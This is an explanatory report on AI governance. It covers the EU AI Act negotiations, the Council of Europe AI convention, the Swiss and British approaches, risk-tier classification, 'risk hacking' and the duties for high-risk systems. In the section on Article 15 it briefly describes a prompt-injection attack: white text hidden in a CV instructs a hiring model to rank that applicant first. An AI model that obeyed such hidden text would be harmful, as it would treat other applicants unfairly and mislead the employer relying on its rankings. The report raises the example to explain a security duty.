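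The Council, the Parliament and the Commission then had to agree on one text, in closed meetings known as trilogues. By late October 2023 they were close to a tiered compromise, which would place some duties on providers of all foundation models and more on providers of the most powerful ones. Spain, which then held the Council presidency, produced a draft on 5 November. It would require providers to supply technical documentation and show that they respected copyright. Those with the most powerful models would also have to assess systemic risks and undergo audits. The negotiators still disagreed over who should define "most powerful". The Council wanted the Commission to do it within 18 months of the law taking effect, while the Parliament wanted the definition in the law itself.

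### The joint paper of November 2023

At a technical meeting of the Council on 9 November, officials from several member states, led by France, Germany and Italy, objected to any rules for foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss.

The three governments circulated a joint paper on 18 November. They wrote that the AI Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as ..." and that the inherent risks lay in the application. According to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), which carries the Reuters report, they instead wanted developers of foundation models to follow codes of conduct and publish model cards. These cards would describe how a model works, what it can do and what its limits are. A new AI governance body could write guidelines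 and check the cards.

There would initially be no sanctions. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* adds that penalties could follow only after repeated breaches of the code, and that the cards would include the results of bias studies. The three governments accepted binding rules for general-purpose AI systems and their uses, but objected to rules for the models inside those systems.

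The sentence about application and technology accurately described the Commission's 2021 bill. By November 2023 it was also a negotiating position, because the Council, in which all three governments sit, had already voted to cover general-purpose AI when it might be used for risky purposes. The proposal for model cards also fits the sentence poorly, because if all the risk lay in the application, a regulator would learn little about safety from a public account of the model's capabilities and biases. The three governments evidently thought such information mattered, and disagreed with the Parliament mainly about whether the law should compel companies to act on it.

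Their reasons were largely economic. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, told Reuters that regulating applications was necessary "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide". Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France, which both developed foundation models, feared that strict rules would leave them further behind their American and Chinese competitors. Opponents also argued that the tiers would create a second regulatory scheme within the law and undermine its risk-based approach.

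The economic argument was weaker against the tiers than against the Parliament's original plan. The strictest duties would have applied to the most powerful models, and most of the companies that made those models were not European, as Taylor Wessing notes. Dropping these duties would have helped OpenAI and Google at least as much as Mistral.

Bareis (2023), in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, argued during the negotiations that the three governments' joint paper would shift the costs of compliance and liability from a few large AI companies to thousands of small businesses and public agencies that adapt those companies' models. Bareis also doubted that self-regulation could be "mandatory" when nobody would enforce it. On 28 November, a group of AI experts wrote to the German government that dropping foundation models from the law would be a historic failure.

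Bareis saw the joint paper as the product of lobbying, and cited Corporate Europe Observatory's finding that technology companies spent more than €97 million a year on lobbying EU institutions. That figure covers lobbying on every issue that concerned the industry, so it shows how much influence the companies could buy but not why three governments changed their minds in November 2023. Bareis also counted Aleph Alpha and Mistral among the "BigTech" companies, although both were small beside Google, and a government might want to protect them without being lobbied.

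### The December compromise

The Commission proposed a compromise on 19 November, the day after the joint paper. Its text dropped the term "foundation model" and distinguished general-purpose AI models from the general-purpose AI systems that contain them. Providers of models would have to produce model cards, and those whose models posed a systemic risk would have further duties. The law would at first measure this risk by computing power. The Commission also took up the idea of codes, proposing non-binding codes of practice to help companies comply.

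Negotiators reached a deal late on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. It imposed binding documentation and copyright duties on providers of general-purpose models, and also required providers of the most capable models to test for and reduce systemic risk. The deal kept codes of practice, but as a way to meet the law's requirements rather than a substitute for them. Developers who released their models openly were exempt from some of the documentation, unless the model posed a systemic risk. This exemption suited Mistral, which had published its first model for anyone to download.

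The Parliament therefore won its main point, that the law should bind model makers directly, while the three governments limited the number of duties on ordinary models. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, criticised the deal within days, but all 27 member states approved the text in February 2024 and the Act entered into force that August. The Act still followed the Commission's original design in its rules for uses, and it set out the rules for models in a separate chapter.

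### The Council of Europe's convention

While the EU was negotiating the AI Act, a larger group of countries was negotiating an AI treaty through the Council of Europe. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU and from the EU's own Council. The treaty, called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, opened for signature in September 2024. Golpayegani and colleagues describe it as technology-neutral because it concentrates on the effects of AI on democracy and the rule of law rather than technical details.

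The convention applies to activities in the life of an AI system, from design to retirement, that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It has no list of high-risk sectors and no threshold for training compute. It would cover a police force that used AI to decide whom to stop, because of the possible effects on the people stopped. The Swiss law firm Homburger notes that the convention itself prohibits nothing and only requires the states that ratify it to assess whether they need specific rules.

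Bär & Karrer, another Swiss firm, explains that the convention does not bind companies directly or give anyone a claim against them, so each country has to write its own laws to carry it out. Countries must apply the convention's rules to their public authorities. For private companies, they can either apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures".

So far, Norway has promised to apply the rules to private actors, while Ukraine has chosen other measures, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU has declared that it will cover private actors through the AI Act. Civil society groups have accused negotiators of watering the treaty down under pressure from the United States, according to a question in the Swiss parliament reproduced in datenrecht.ch's *Take-Aways (AI)*. The clearest sign of a weaker text is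 that governments can choose whether to apply its rules to companies. At its minimum, the convention would do nothing specific about the retailer's applicant-ranking tool, though it would cover the same tool in a government ministry.

In November 2024, the Council of Europe adopted a human rights, democracy and rule of law impact assessment, called HUDERIA, to help countries assess the risks of AI systems. An assessor first collects facts about what the system is for, how its developers built it and where people will use it. If these facts show that a full assessment is worth doing, the assessor consults the people whom the system may affect and then rates each possible harm by its probability and by how grave, widespread and reversible it would be. Finally, the assessor plans how to prevent or reduce the harms and how to offer a remedy to anyone who suffers them.

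If the retailer followed the method, its letter-drafting tool would probably need only the first step. For the ranking tool, it would have to consult job applicants or their representatives, whom a purely technical test of the model would leave out. The method resembles the German pyramid, but it gives the assessor questions to answer instead of a fixed level with fixed duties. It is also voluntary, so countries that ratify the convention must have some way to assess and reduce risks but may choose a different method.

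The convention was not yet in force in October 2026. Albania had become the 21st signatory in June, according to the Council of Europe (2026), but five signatories must ratify the convention before it can take effect, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. Only the EU, which is not a member state, had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. At least four more signatories still had to ratify it, and it would then take effect after three months or slightly longer.

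### Switzerland's sector-by-sector plan

Switzerland is using the convention as the starting point for its own rules. It belongs to the Council of Europe but not to the EU, so it did not have to adopt the AI Act. In February 2025 its government, the Federal Council, decided to ratify the convention and change existing laws where necessary, sector by sector, instead of creating a Swiss version of the Act.

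*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page from the Swiss federal communications office (OFCOM) last updated in October, describes the plan. General rules would cover only matters central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. Other changes would go into the laws for each sector, such as healthcare or transport. Guidelines, industry standards and voluntary commitments would supplement them. According to a summary on Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, the new rules from the convention are expected to apply mainly to state bodies.

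Switzerland currently imposes no duties simply because a system contains AI. A hospital that uses an AI diagnostic tool must follow medical device law, and an employer that ranks applicants with software must follow data protection law. Those laws are binding but were not written with AI in mind. The plan would fill gaps in them without creating a new category of high-risk AI.

This approach lets people who already know each sector write its rules, but each gap needs its own amendment, and the work is running late. The Federal Council first wanted a draft law ready for public consultation by the end of 2026, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI*, but by October 2026 the consultation had slipped to spring 2027. The draft will contain rules on transparency, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. So far OFCOM has surveyed what federal agencies are doing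 in each sector and produced a toolkit that companies and trade associations can use to write their own voluntary codes.

Some Swiss companies will have to follow the EU's AI Act whatever the Swiss parliament decides. As Golpayegani and colleagues explain, the Act also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if the results of their systems affect people inside it. A Zurich firm that sells an applicant-ranking tool to a German retailer is one example.

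The plan does little to address the dangers of very capable models, because no single sector is responsible for them. Switzerland will host an international AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, and a motion in parliament called for international rules on severe AI risks. Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reported that the Federal Council rejected the motion in November 2026, although it shared some of the concern.

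### Britain's regulators and its testing institute

The United Kingdom also relies on existing sector laws, but combines them with a state body that tests models. In a white paper of March 2023, the government at the time said it would look at the likely outcome of each application rather than assign risk levels to whole sectors or technologies. It argued that an online clothing shop's customer-service chatbot should not face the same rules as a similar chatbot that helps to diagnose patients.

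The British government asked existing regulators, such as those for medicines, finance and data protection, to apply five principles, including safety, fairness and the chance to contest a decision. It did not put the principles into law, so binding duties in Britain usually come from older laws that apply with or without AI. If the retailer's ranking tool puts women at a disadvantage, rejected applicants can sue under equality law. But the retailer does not have to show in advance that the tool is fair, which the AI Act's high-risk rules would require, so the British approach depends much more on somebody noticing the harm afterwards.

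In November 2023, shortly before France, Germany and Italy circulated their joint paper, Britain set up the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its staff examine advanced models for dangerous abilities, regardless of their intended use. Britain had an official body to study capabilities before the EU agreed on its rules for models. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits the institute with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents, but thinks it is on a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

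The institute can test models but has no legal right to demand them. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed this among ten gaps in Britain's rules in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026). The others included the lack of mandatory incident reporting, safety evidence before a model's release, controls on how companies use models internally, and any power to stop a dangerous model. Most of these gaps concern what a developer does before any customer has chosen a use, so stronger sector regulators would not close them. The reason, according to the committee's summary, is that the most advanced AI can serve many purposes, while a conventional tool performs a specific task.

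In October 2026 the British government announced measures against the risks of increasingly powerful AI, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). They include changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents, according to Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026). But ministers were still struggling to agree on how far new rules should go and which risks they should address, according to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026).

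## How does the AI Act decide which risk tier a use falls into?

The AI Act sorts systems mainly by using lists. A provider first checks whether its system's use is a prohibited practice. If it isn't, the provider checks whether the system is a safety part of a regulated product, and then whether its purpose is among the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. A use listed there is high-risk unless it qualifies for an exemption. The provider also checks whether it must tell people that AI is involved. The Act leaves everything else largely unregulated, apart from a general duty on providers and deployers to help their staff understand the AI they work with.

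In most cases no official confirms a system's classification in advance. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, describe classification as the provider's own assessment, supervised by market surveillance authorities. They also explain how to determine a system's intended purpose. If a software firm's sales brochure shows its product screening job applicants, the firm can't avoid the high-risk tier by forbidding that use in its terms of service.

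### Prohibited practices

Article 5 originally contained eight prohibitions, which have applied since February 2025. They cover:

- manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques, if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to
- exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, under the same condition
- social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life
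- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality
- building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately copying images from the internet or security cameras
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education
- using biometric data to deduce traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation
- live recognition of people at a distance by the police in public places

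Several of these prohibitions have exceptions. Under strict conditions, the police may use live face recognition to look for a kidnapped child or to prevent an imminent terrorist attack. Even in the strictest tier, then, whether a system is lawful depends on what it is used for, and the police can break the law if they keep using the same cameras and software once the search ends.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions in July 2026, one on realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people who have not consented, and one on child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), which refers to apps that turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images.

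A deployer breaks the new rules only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. Providers may not sell a system intended for this purpose. They also may not sell a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes, unless the provider has taken reasonable steps to prevent this. Those steps could include removing certain images from the training data, training the model to refuse, or filtering its output. Unlike the rest of the procedure, this second rule for providers depends on what a system can readily produce as well as on what its provider says it is for.

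The rule on intimate images also has to deal with missing context, since a model can't determine who has consented and that information must come from elsewhere. The European Parliament and Council explain that an app intended for such images must be distributed in a way that lets the provider collect and prove consent.

### AI inside regulated products

The first route to the high-risk tier, in Article 6(1), is for products that already have their own safety laws. Annex I lists these laws, including those in Section A on toys, lifts, medical devices and radio equipment. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the listed law requires an outside body to check that product.

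The 2026 amendments narrowed the definition of "safety component" because lawmakers thought the old one risked covering too much. A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used only for convenience, efficiency or other matters unrelated to safety doesn't count.

An AI system that recognises a person standing in a lift doorway and keeps the doors from closing has a safety function. A system that predicts which floors will be busy and sends empty lifts there only saves time. But if a fault in the second system could make the lift move with its doors open, it would also be a safety component, whatever the manufacturer intended. Another amendment covers products that need an outside check only because of matters such as radio interference. If the interference does not affect health or safety,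 that check does not make the AI high-risk.

The amendments also moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, which already contained cars and aircraft. The AI Act's requirements mostly don't apply directly to products in Section B, and the laws for each kind of product have to include equivalent rules instead. The Commission must write these rules for machinery in time for them to apply by August 2028. An AI system that stops an industrial press when a hand gets too close is therefore still subject to AI safety requirements, but most of them will be in machinery law.

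### The eight listed areas

The second route, in Article 6(2), leads to Annex III. The annex has eight areas, and within each one it names particular uses:

1. **Biometrics:** recognising people at a distance, sorting them by sensitive traits, and inferring emotions, where Article 5 does not prohibit this.
2. **Critical infrastructure:** safety components for road traffic, for important digital infrastructure, and for supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity.
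3. **Education and vocational training:** deciding on admissions, marking work, choosing a suitable level of education, and detecting cheating in tests.
4. **Employment:** recruiting, promoting and dismissing people, monitoring their performance, and giving them tasks according to their behaviour or personality.
5. **Essential services:** deciding who gets public benefits, scoring credit, pricing life and health insurance, and ranking emergency calls.
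6. **Law enforcement:** for example, assessing how reliable evidence is.
7. **Migration, asylum and border control:** for example, helping officials to examine asylum applications.
8. **Justice and democratic processes:** helping judges to research and apply the law, and influencing how people vote.

Annex III covers only specific uses within these areas. It does not mention programs that draw up school timetables, for example, and nobody's admission or marks depend on them. Some of the distinctions are narrow. The list includes pricing health insurance but not car insurance, and the entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

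### The exemption for low-risk systems

Some systems listed in Annex III do only minor work. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights and meets at least one of four conditions.

The first condition is that the system performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicates among job applications. The second is that it improves work a person has already finished, for example by polishing the language of a report. The third is that it looks for patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from those patterns, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review. A school might use such a system to check whether a teacher's marks for one class were unusually harsh. The fourth is that the system only prepares for an assessment, for example by translating documents that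 an official will read.

A system in Annex III that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting how well they will work. This rule covers many of the tools that providers would most like to exempt, since hiring and credit-scoring tools are usually meant to evaluate people.

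A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the full assessment. The database entry must state which condition the provider relies on, but since the 2026 amendments it no longer has to summarize the provider's grounds. A rejected applicant who looks up the tool may find that its provider considers it "preparatory" without learning why.

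### Transparency duties

Article 50 applies to systems that could mislead people about whether they are dealing with a person or where content came from. Providers must make sure people know when they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. They must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that other software can detect, unless the tool only helps with ordinary editing. Deployers must tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric data. They must also label deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, though the text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

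Piñeiro (2026) reports in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* that the Commission issued guidelines on these transparency duties on 20 July 2026, shortly before the duties began to apply. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output.

Many descriptions of the Act have four risk levels because of Article 50. The European Parliamentary Research Service draws a pyramid with prohibited practices at the top, then high risk, transparency risk and minimal risk. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gil Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) lists only three. It leaves out the transparency level, often called "limited risk", because legal scholars, including Gil Gasiola in an earlier article, have argued that it is not a distinct level of risk.

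Three risk levels, with transparency as a separate check, fit the law better than four, although four are easier to draw. The transparency duties in Article 50 depend on what a system does, such as holding a conversation or generating a picture, and a high-risk system may do those things too. A tool that lawfully reads people's emotions, for example, is high-risk and is also subject to a transparency duty.

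### The retailer's four uses

The retailer from the earlier example uses one language model for four jobs, and the procedure gives a different result for each.

| Use | Deciding provision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters | No entry in Article 5, Annex I or Annex III; Article 50(2) | Largely free for the retailer, though the tool's provider must mark the generated text |
| Answering customers on the website | Article 50(1) and (2) | Transparency duties |
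| Ranking job applicants | Article 6(2) and Annex III, point 4(a) | High-risk, with no exemption because ranking applicants is profiling |
| Inferring call-centre employees' emotions | Article 5(1)(f) | Prohibited |

Small changes in use can change these results. If the website's chatbot also decided which customers could pay in instalments, it would be assessing their creditworthiness, which is a high-risk use under point 5(b) of Annex III. If office staff started pasting job applications into the letter-drafting tool and asking it whom to interview, the retailer would have changed the tool's purpose. Under Article 25, the retailer could become the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties.

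The call-centre tool is the most sensitive to such changes. Article 5(1)(f) permits emotion recognition at work for medical or safety reasons. In its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the Commission read this exception narrowly. Safety means protecting life and health, so an employer cannot use the exception to prevent theft or watch for burnout among staff in general. The exception might cover a system that detects panic in the voice of a worker handling dangerous chemicals so that a colleague can step in. The system would then be high-risk under point 1(c) of Annex III, and the employer would have to tell the worker about it under Article 50(3).

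Gil Gasiola and colleagues explain the exception as weighing harm against purpose. A good enough purpose moves the system from the prohibited tier to the high-risk one, even though it intrudes on the worker just as much.

The prohibition doesn't cover detecting that a driver is tired, because fatigue doesn't count as an emotion under the Act. It also doesn't cover customers. According to the 2025 guidelines, a call centre may analyse callers' voices for anger, for instance to help employees cope with difficult calls, although this use is still high-risk. It can therefore be lawful to use software to detect a customer's emotions but unlawful to use it on the employee in the same call. This distinction makes sense if the main worry is an employer's power over its staff, who can't easily object or leave.

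The distinction between voices and text is harder to defend. The Commission reads the prohibition as covering only emotions inferred from biometric data, which includes voices and faces. If the retailer's employees answered customers in writing, a system that inferred their mood from their choice of words would fall outside the prohibition, though the employees might find it just as intrusive. The system could still be high-risk under the employment heading if the retailer used it to monitor their performance.

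### Human involvement and combined systems

Under the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines, human involvement does not remove a system's high-risk status, though software firms often stress that a person makes the final decision. The retailer's ranking tool stays high-risk even if a personnel manager reads the ranking and decides whom to interview. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a consultancy's summary, lists human involvement and complex or agentic systems among the topics the draft clarifies.

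This fits the wording of Annex III, which includes many tools that only inform a decision, such as those that help judges or asylum officials. It also prevents providers from escaping the rules by simply adding an "approve" button. A human reviewer may still affect whether a system qualifies under the third condition of the exemption, and human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems.

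The draft also treats combined systems as one. Suppose the software firm splits its ranking tool into three programs. The first extracts facts from each application, the second scores each applicant, and the third sorts the scores. On its own, the first program seems to perform a narrow procedural task, and the third does little more than arithmetic. Together, the three programs rank job applicants, so the combination is high-risk.

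The rule will probably matter more as companies build agents that pass work to other programs. It may also be hard to apply, because someone has to decide which programs belong to a combination. If the program that extracts facts is a standard product with hundreds of customers, its maker may not know that one of them has connected it to a hiring tool.

The Act required the Commission to issue these guidelines by February 2026, so even the draft was late. The consultation ran until 23 July, and the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*. It had apparently not done so by late November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) covered the Commission's latest work on the Act but reported no final guidelines on classification. Even the final version will not be binding, and only the Court of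 Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### How the lists change

The Commission must review Annex III every year and can change it without a full new law. Under Article 7, it can add a use that belongs to one of the eight existing areas and poses a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed. It can remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk if removing it does not lower the overall level of protection. Parliament or the Council can block such a change within three months, or six if either of them asks for more time.

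Article 7 gives the Commission eleven criteria for comparing risks. They include how many people the use could harm, how much power the deployer has over them, whether they can realistically avoid the system, whether the result is reversible, and what benefits the use is likely to bring. This list is the closest the Act comes to a general account of what makes a use risky, but the Act doesn't assign weights to the criteria.

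The Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas. It could probably add the pricing of car insurance, which fits under essential services. It would struggle to add AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners, because loneliness and emotional dependence fit none of the eight areas. Uuk notes that in November 2026 the Act's Advisory Forum, a body that represents companies and civil society, discussed AI companions as a possible topic for its work. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to add a ninth area covering them. The Commission must report on the need for new areas by August 2028 and every four years after that.

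Only the lawmakers can change the prohibitions in Article 5. But the Commission can widen or narrow the high-risk tier without amending Annex III, by adjusting the four conditions for the exemption.

### How many systems are high-risk?

In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk. appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, tested this in 2023 by classifying 106 business AI systems under a draft of the Act. It found that 18% were high-risk and 42% were not. It could not classify the remaining 40%, so the high-risk share of its sample could have been from 18% to 58%.

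The sample was not random, and systems for personnel departments and other business functions are more likely than most to appear in Annex III. The study therefore can't show that the Commission's estimate for the whole economy was wrong. The 40% is more informative because it suggests that specialists with time to study the law often could not tell which tier applied. Much of the doubt concerned critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety.

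Both figures also predate the final text, whose four-condition exemption and narrower definition of a safety component should each have lowered the share. In the general part of its 2026 draft, the European Commission calls the high-risk category "limited and proportionate" but gives no new percentage. A percentage of systems would also be a poor measure of how many people the rules protect, because a tool that ranks millions of applicants counts the same as a program that sorts one company's invoices.

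### Risk hacking

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, but its procedure gives providers no method for estimating or combining the two. Gil Gasiola and colleagues point out that the Commission did not supply one in its 2021 impact assessment or in its later guidelines. The Act still relies on such judgements when the Commission changes Annex III, when a provider claims that a listed system poses no significant risk, and when someone has to decide whether a manipulative system is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A provider that can choose its own method can choose one that puts its system in a lower tier, which the three researchers call "risk hacking".

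One opportunity is the choice of whether to measure the probability of harm per application or per year. Suppose the retailer's tool wrongly rejects a qualified person once in every 1,000 applications, and the retailer receives 2,000 applications a year. The probability of harm per application is 0.1%. If the errors are independent, it is also correct to say that the tool has about an 86% chance of wrongly rejecting at least one qualified person during the year.

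Another is to collect little evidence. A provider that tested the same tool on 100 applications would have about a 90% chance of seeing no such error. If it saw none and treated probability simply as the share of trials in which an error occurred, it could report a risk of zero. A cautious statistician would conclude from the same results only that the error rate was probably below 3%. Gil Gasiola and colleagues warn that treating the observed share as the probability rewards providers for gathering less data.

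Severity is no easier to measure. Money is a convenient measure of damage to property, but hardly of damage to free speech or democracy. Courts do sometimes award money for the violation of a right. An EU court, for example, ordered the Commission to pay €400 to someone whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred outside the EU. But compensating one person does little to show how a loss of privacy compares with an unfair rejection. The researchers think it is more realistic to rank harms from less to more serious, as courts do when they decide which of two rights should prevail.

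Multiplying the two quantities, as engineers often do, and adding up the results for all the possible events gives the expected risk:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here P(E) is the probability of a harmful event and s(E) is its severity. The formula's weakness is that it can rate a terrible outcome as low risk if its probability is tiny. For example, a nuisance with a severity of 2 and a probability of one in ten has an expected risk of 0.2, while a disaster with a severity of 1,000,000 and a probability of one in ten million has an expected risk of 0.1. The nuisance therefore appears to need stricter rules.

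Gil Gasiola and colleagues propose a "severity-first" approach instead. An assessor first judges how serious each harm would be, sets aside those below a threshold, and then estimates the probability of the rest. A threshold of 100 would exclude the nuisance but keep the disaster. The order matters because an assessor who started by setting aside improbable events would have excluded the disaster.

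They argue that the Act already implies this order. The ban on live face recognition by the police depends on how seriously it interferes with people's rights, not on how often it goes wrong. Annex III lists uses with serious consequences, and probability is considered afterwards, through the exemption. They would combine this with a balancing test based on the benefits of a use and the costs of regulating it, under which the use would go in the lowest tier that leaves an acceptable risk. They also recommend that providers report estimates under several definitions of probability, which would make it easier to spot when a provider has picked the definition that suits it.

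Assessing severity first would prevent the crudest form of risk hacking, in which a provider multiplies a grave harm by a low probability and declares it minor. Some risk hacking would remain possible, because the provider still judges severity and a very low probability can still move a system down a tier at the last step. The proposal is also more an interpretation of the Act than a method that two assessors could use to reach the same answer.

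For most systems, though, providers have less room to manipulate numbers than the term suggests. The retailer's ranking tool is high-risk because Annex III names its purpose, whatever its estimated error rate. The four conditions for the exemption describe tasks rather than probabilities, so a provider that wants to leave the high-risk tier has more to gain from how it describes the system. It might call a scoring tool a "document organiser" or its output "preparatory". Authorities can reclassify such a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules, but they first have to notice the misclassification, and the shorter database entries give them and everyone else less information.

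## What must be done for a high-risk use, by whom and from when?

The tool that ranks the retailer's job applicants is high-risk because Annex III of the AI Act lists its purpose. Most of the work falls on the software firm that built it. As the provider, the firm must design the tool to meet Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, check that it does, and keep monitoring it after the sale. The retailer, as the deployer, has fewer duties, which mostly concern how its staff use the tool. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days before that date moved the start to 2 December 2027.

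### What the provider must build in

Article 8 makes the technical requirements depend on the system's intended purpose and the current state of the art. Most of the articles that follow also mention the intended purpose, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the whole Act with the changes marked.

**Risk management (Article 9).** The software firm must list the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that it can foresee when employers use the tool as intended. It must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as a manager who never looks below the top 20 names. It should first try to remove each risk through the design, then control what remains, and then give employers the information and training they need. Any remaining risk must be "acceptable", but the Act doesn't say how much risk is acceptable. If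 employers will use the tool to choose apprentices, some of them under 18, the firm must consider how the tool affects minors.

**Data (Article 10).** Training and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors for the system's purpose. They must also suit the place and setting in which the system will be used. Applications from American office workers would be a poor basis for a tool that ranks German shop assistants, even if every record were accurate.

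The firm must also look for bias, and may need to know which applicants belong to an ethnic minority or have a disability. Data protection law restricts the use of such information. Article 4a, which the 2026 amendment added, allows firms to use it to detect and correct bias if other data, including artificial data, would not be adequate. The firm must protect the data, keep them from other parties and delete them afterwards. The old text gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council extended it to deployers and to the makers of other systems and models. The retailer could therefore now use such data to test its own rankings for bias, though Article 4a doesn't require it to.

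The firm did not train the underlying language model, so it can't answer every question about the data alone. Under Article 25, it and the laboratory must agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs. The 2021 bill had no such rule. Since the amendment, a breach can lead to a fine. But the Act also protects trade secrets, so the firm may learn how the laboratory tested for bias without seeing the training data.

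**Documentation and logs (Articles 11 and 12).** Before selling the tool, the firm must compile a technical file that shows how it meets the requirements. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The tool must also record events automatically, so that someone can later trace what went wrong. For systems that recognise people at a distance, the Act specifies some of what the logs must contain, such as who checked each match. For a hiring tool, the firm has to work out what to log based on the tool's purpose.

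Under Article 13, the firm must give the retailer instructions that explain what the tool is for, how accurate it is and when it may cause harm. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover how well the tool works for particular groups of people. If the tool scores applicants less reliably when they write in a second language, the retailer should be able to read that before buying it.

**Human oversight (Article 14).** The design must let a person understand the tool's limits, disregard its output and stop it. It must also help that person stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. The measures needed depend on the risk, the context and how independently the system acts. When a system identifies someone at a distance, two people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, but the Act sets no such rule for hiring.

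**Accuracy, robustness and security (Article 15).** The tool must be accurate enough for its purpose, and the firm must state the level of accuracy in the instructions. Measuring accuracy is difficult, and the missing standards make it harder. The firm must also protect the tool against manipulation. For example, an applicant might hide white text in a CV instructing the language model to rank it first.

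These articles contain hardly any numbers. "Sufficiently representative" and "appropriate" accuracy mean different things for ranking applicants and for controlling a gas supply, and a fixed figure would be too strict for some uses and too lax for others. But the provider, which has an interest in the outcome, makes the first judgement about what is sufficient.

### The check before sale

For most high-risk uses in Annex III, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. Under Article 43, it checks its own quality management system, technical file and development process, and no outsider has to examine the tool at this stage. If the provider is satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in the EU database.

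Biometrics is the only one of the eight areas where providers cannot always assess their own systems. They can do so only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission can adopt as a substitute. Otherwise they need a check by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved. While the standards are missing, a system that detects panic in the voices of chemical workers would need this outside check, but a tool that ranks two million job applicants would not. This difference is hard to explain by the severity of the harm alone.

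AI in a regulated product goes through the assessment procedure for that product. For example, a notified body that already examines certain medical devices would also check the AI requirements. The amendment makes clear that adding an AI safety component doesn't by itself force a manufacturer to use an outside body. A toy maker that is allowed to assess its own toys can still do so, provided it has also followed standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. To avoid a shortage of assessors, the amendment lets bodies approved under product laws also assess AI if they have already shown that they meet certain conditions. These bodies must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

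A provider that substantially modifies its system has to repeat the assessment. For a system that continues to learn after the sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

### After the sale

Article 72 requires the firm to collect and analyse information about how the tool performs throughout its life. This is especially important in hiring, because the firm never meets the applicants and can't see whom the retailer rejected by mistake. It needs data from the retailer, whose staff may not notice these mistakes either. The firm must follow a written monitoring plan. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for the plan, which could leave providers only three months to use them before the high-risk rules start.

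If the tool turns out not to meet the requirements, the firm must correct it, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. Under Article 73, the firm must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within ten if someone has died. The limit is two days for widespread breaches and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A breach of EU rights law can be a serious incident, so the firm may have to report that its tool marked down applicants with foreign-sounding names.

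### What the employer must do

Article 26 requires the retailer to follow the tool's instructions and have someone with the necessary competence, training and authority oversee it. A junior assistant who has ten minutes to approve a list and no power to change it would not qualify. Any input data the retailer controls must be relevant and representative for the tool's purpose. The retailer must keep the logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the tool endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must stop using the tool and tell the provider and the authorities.

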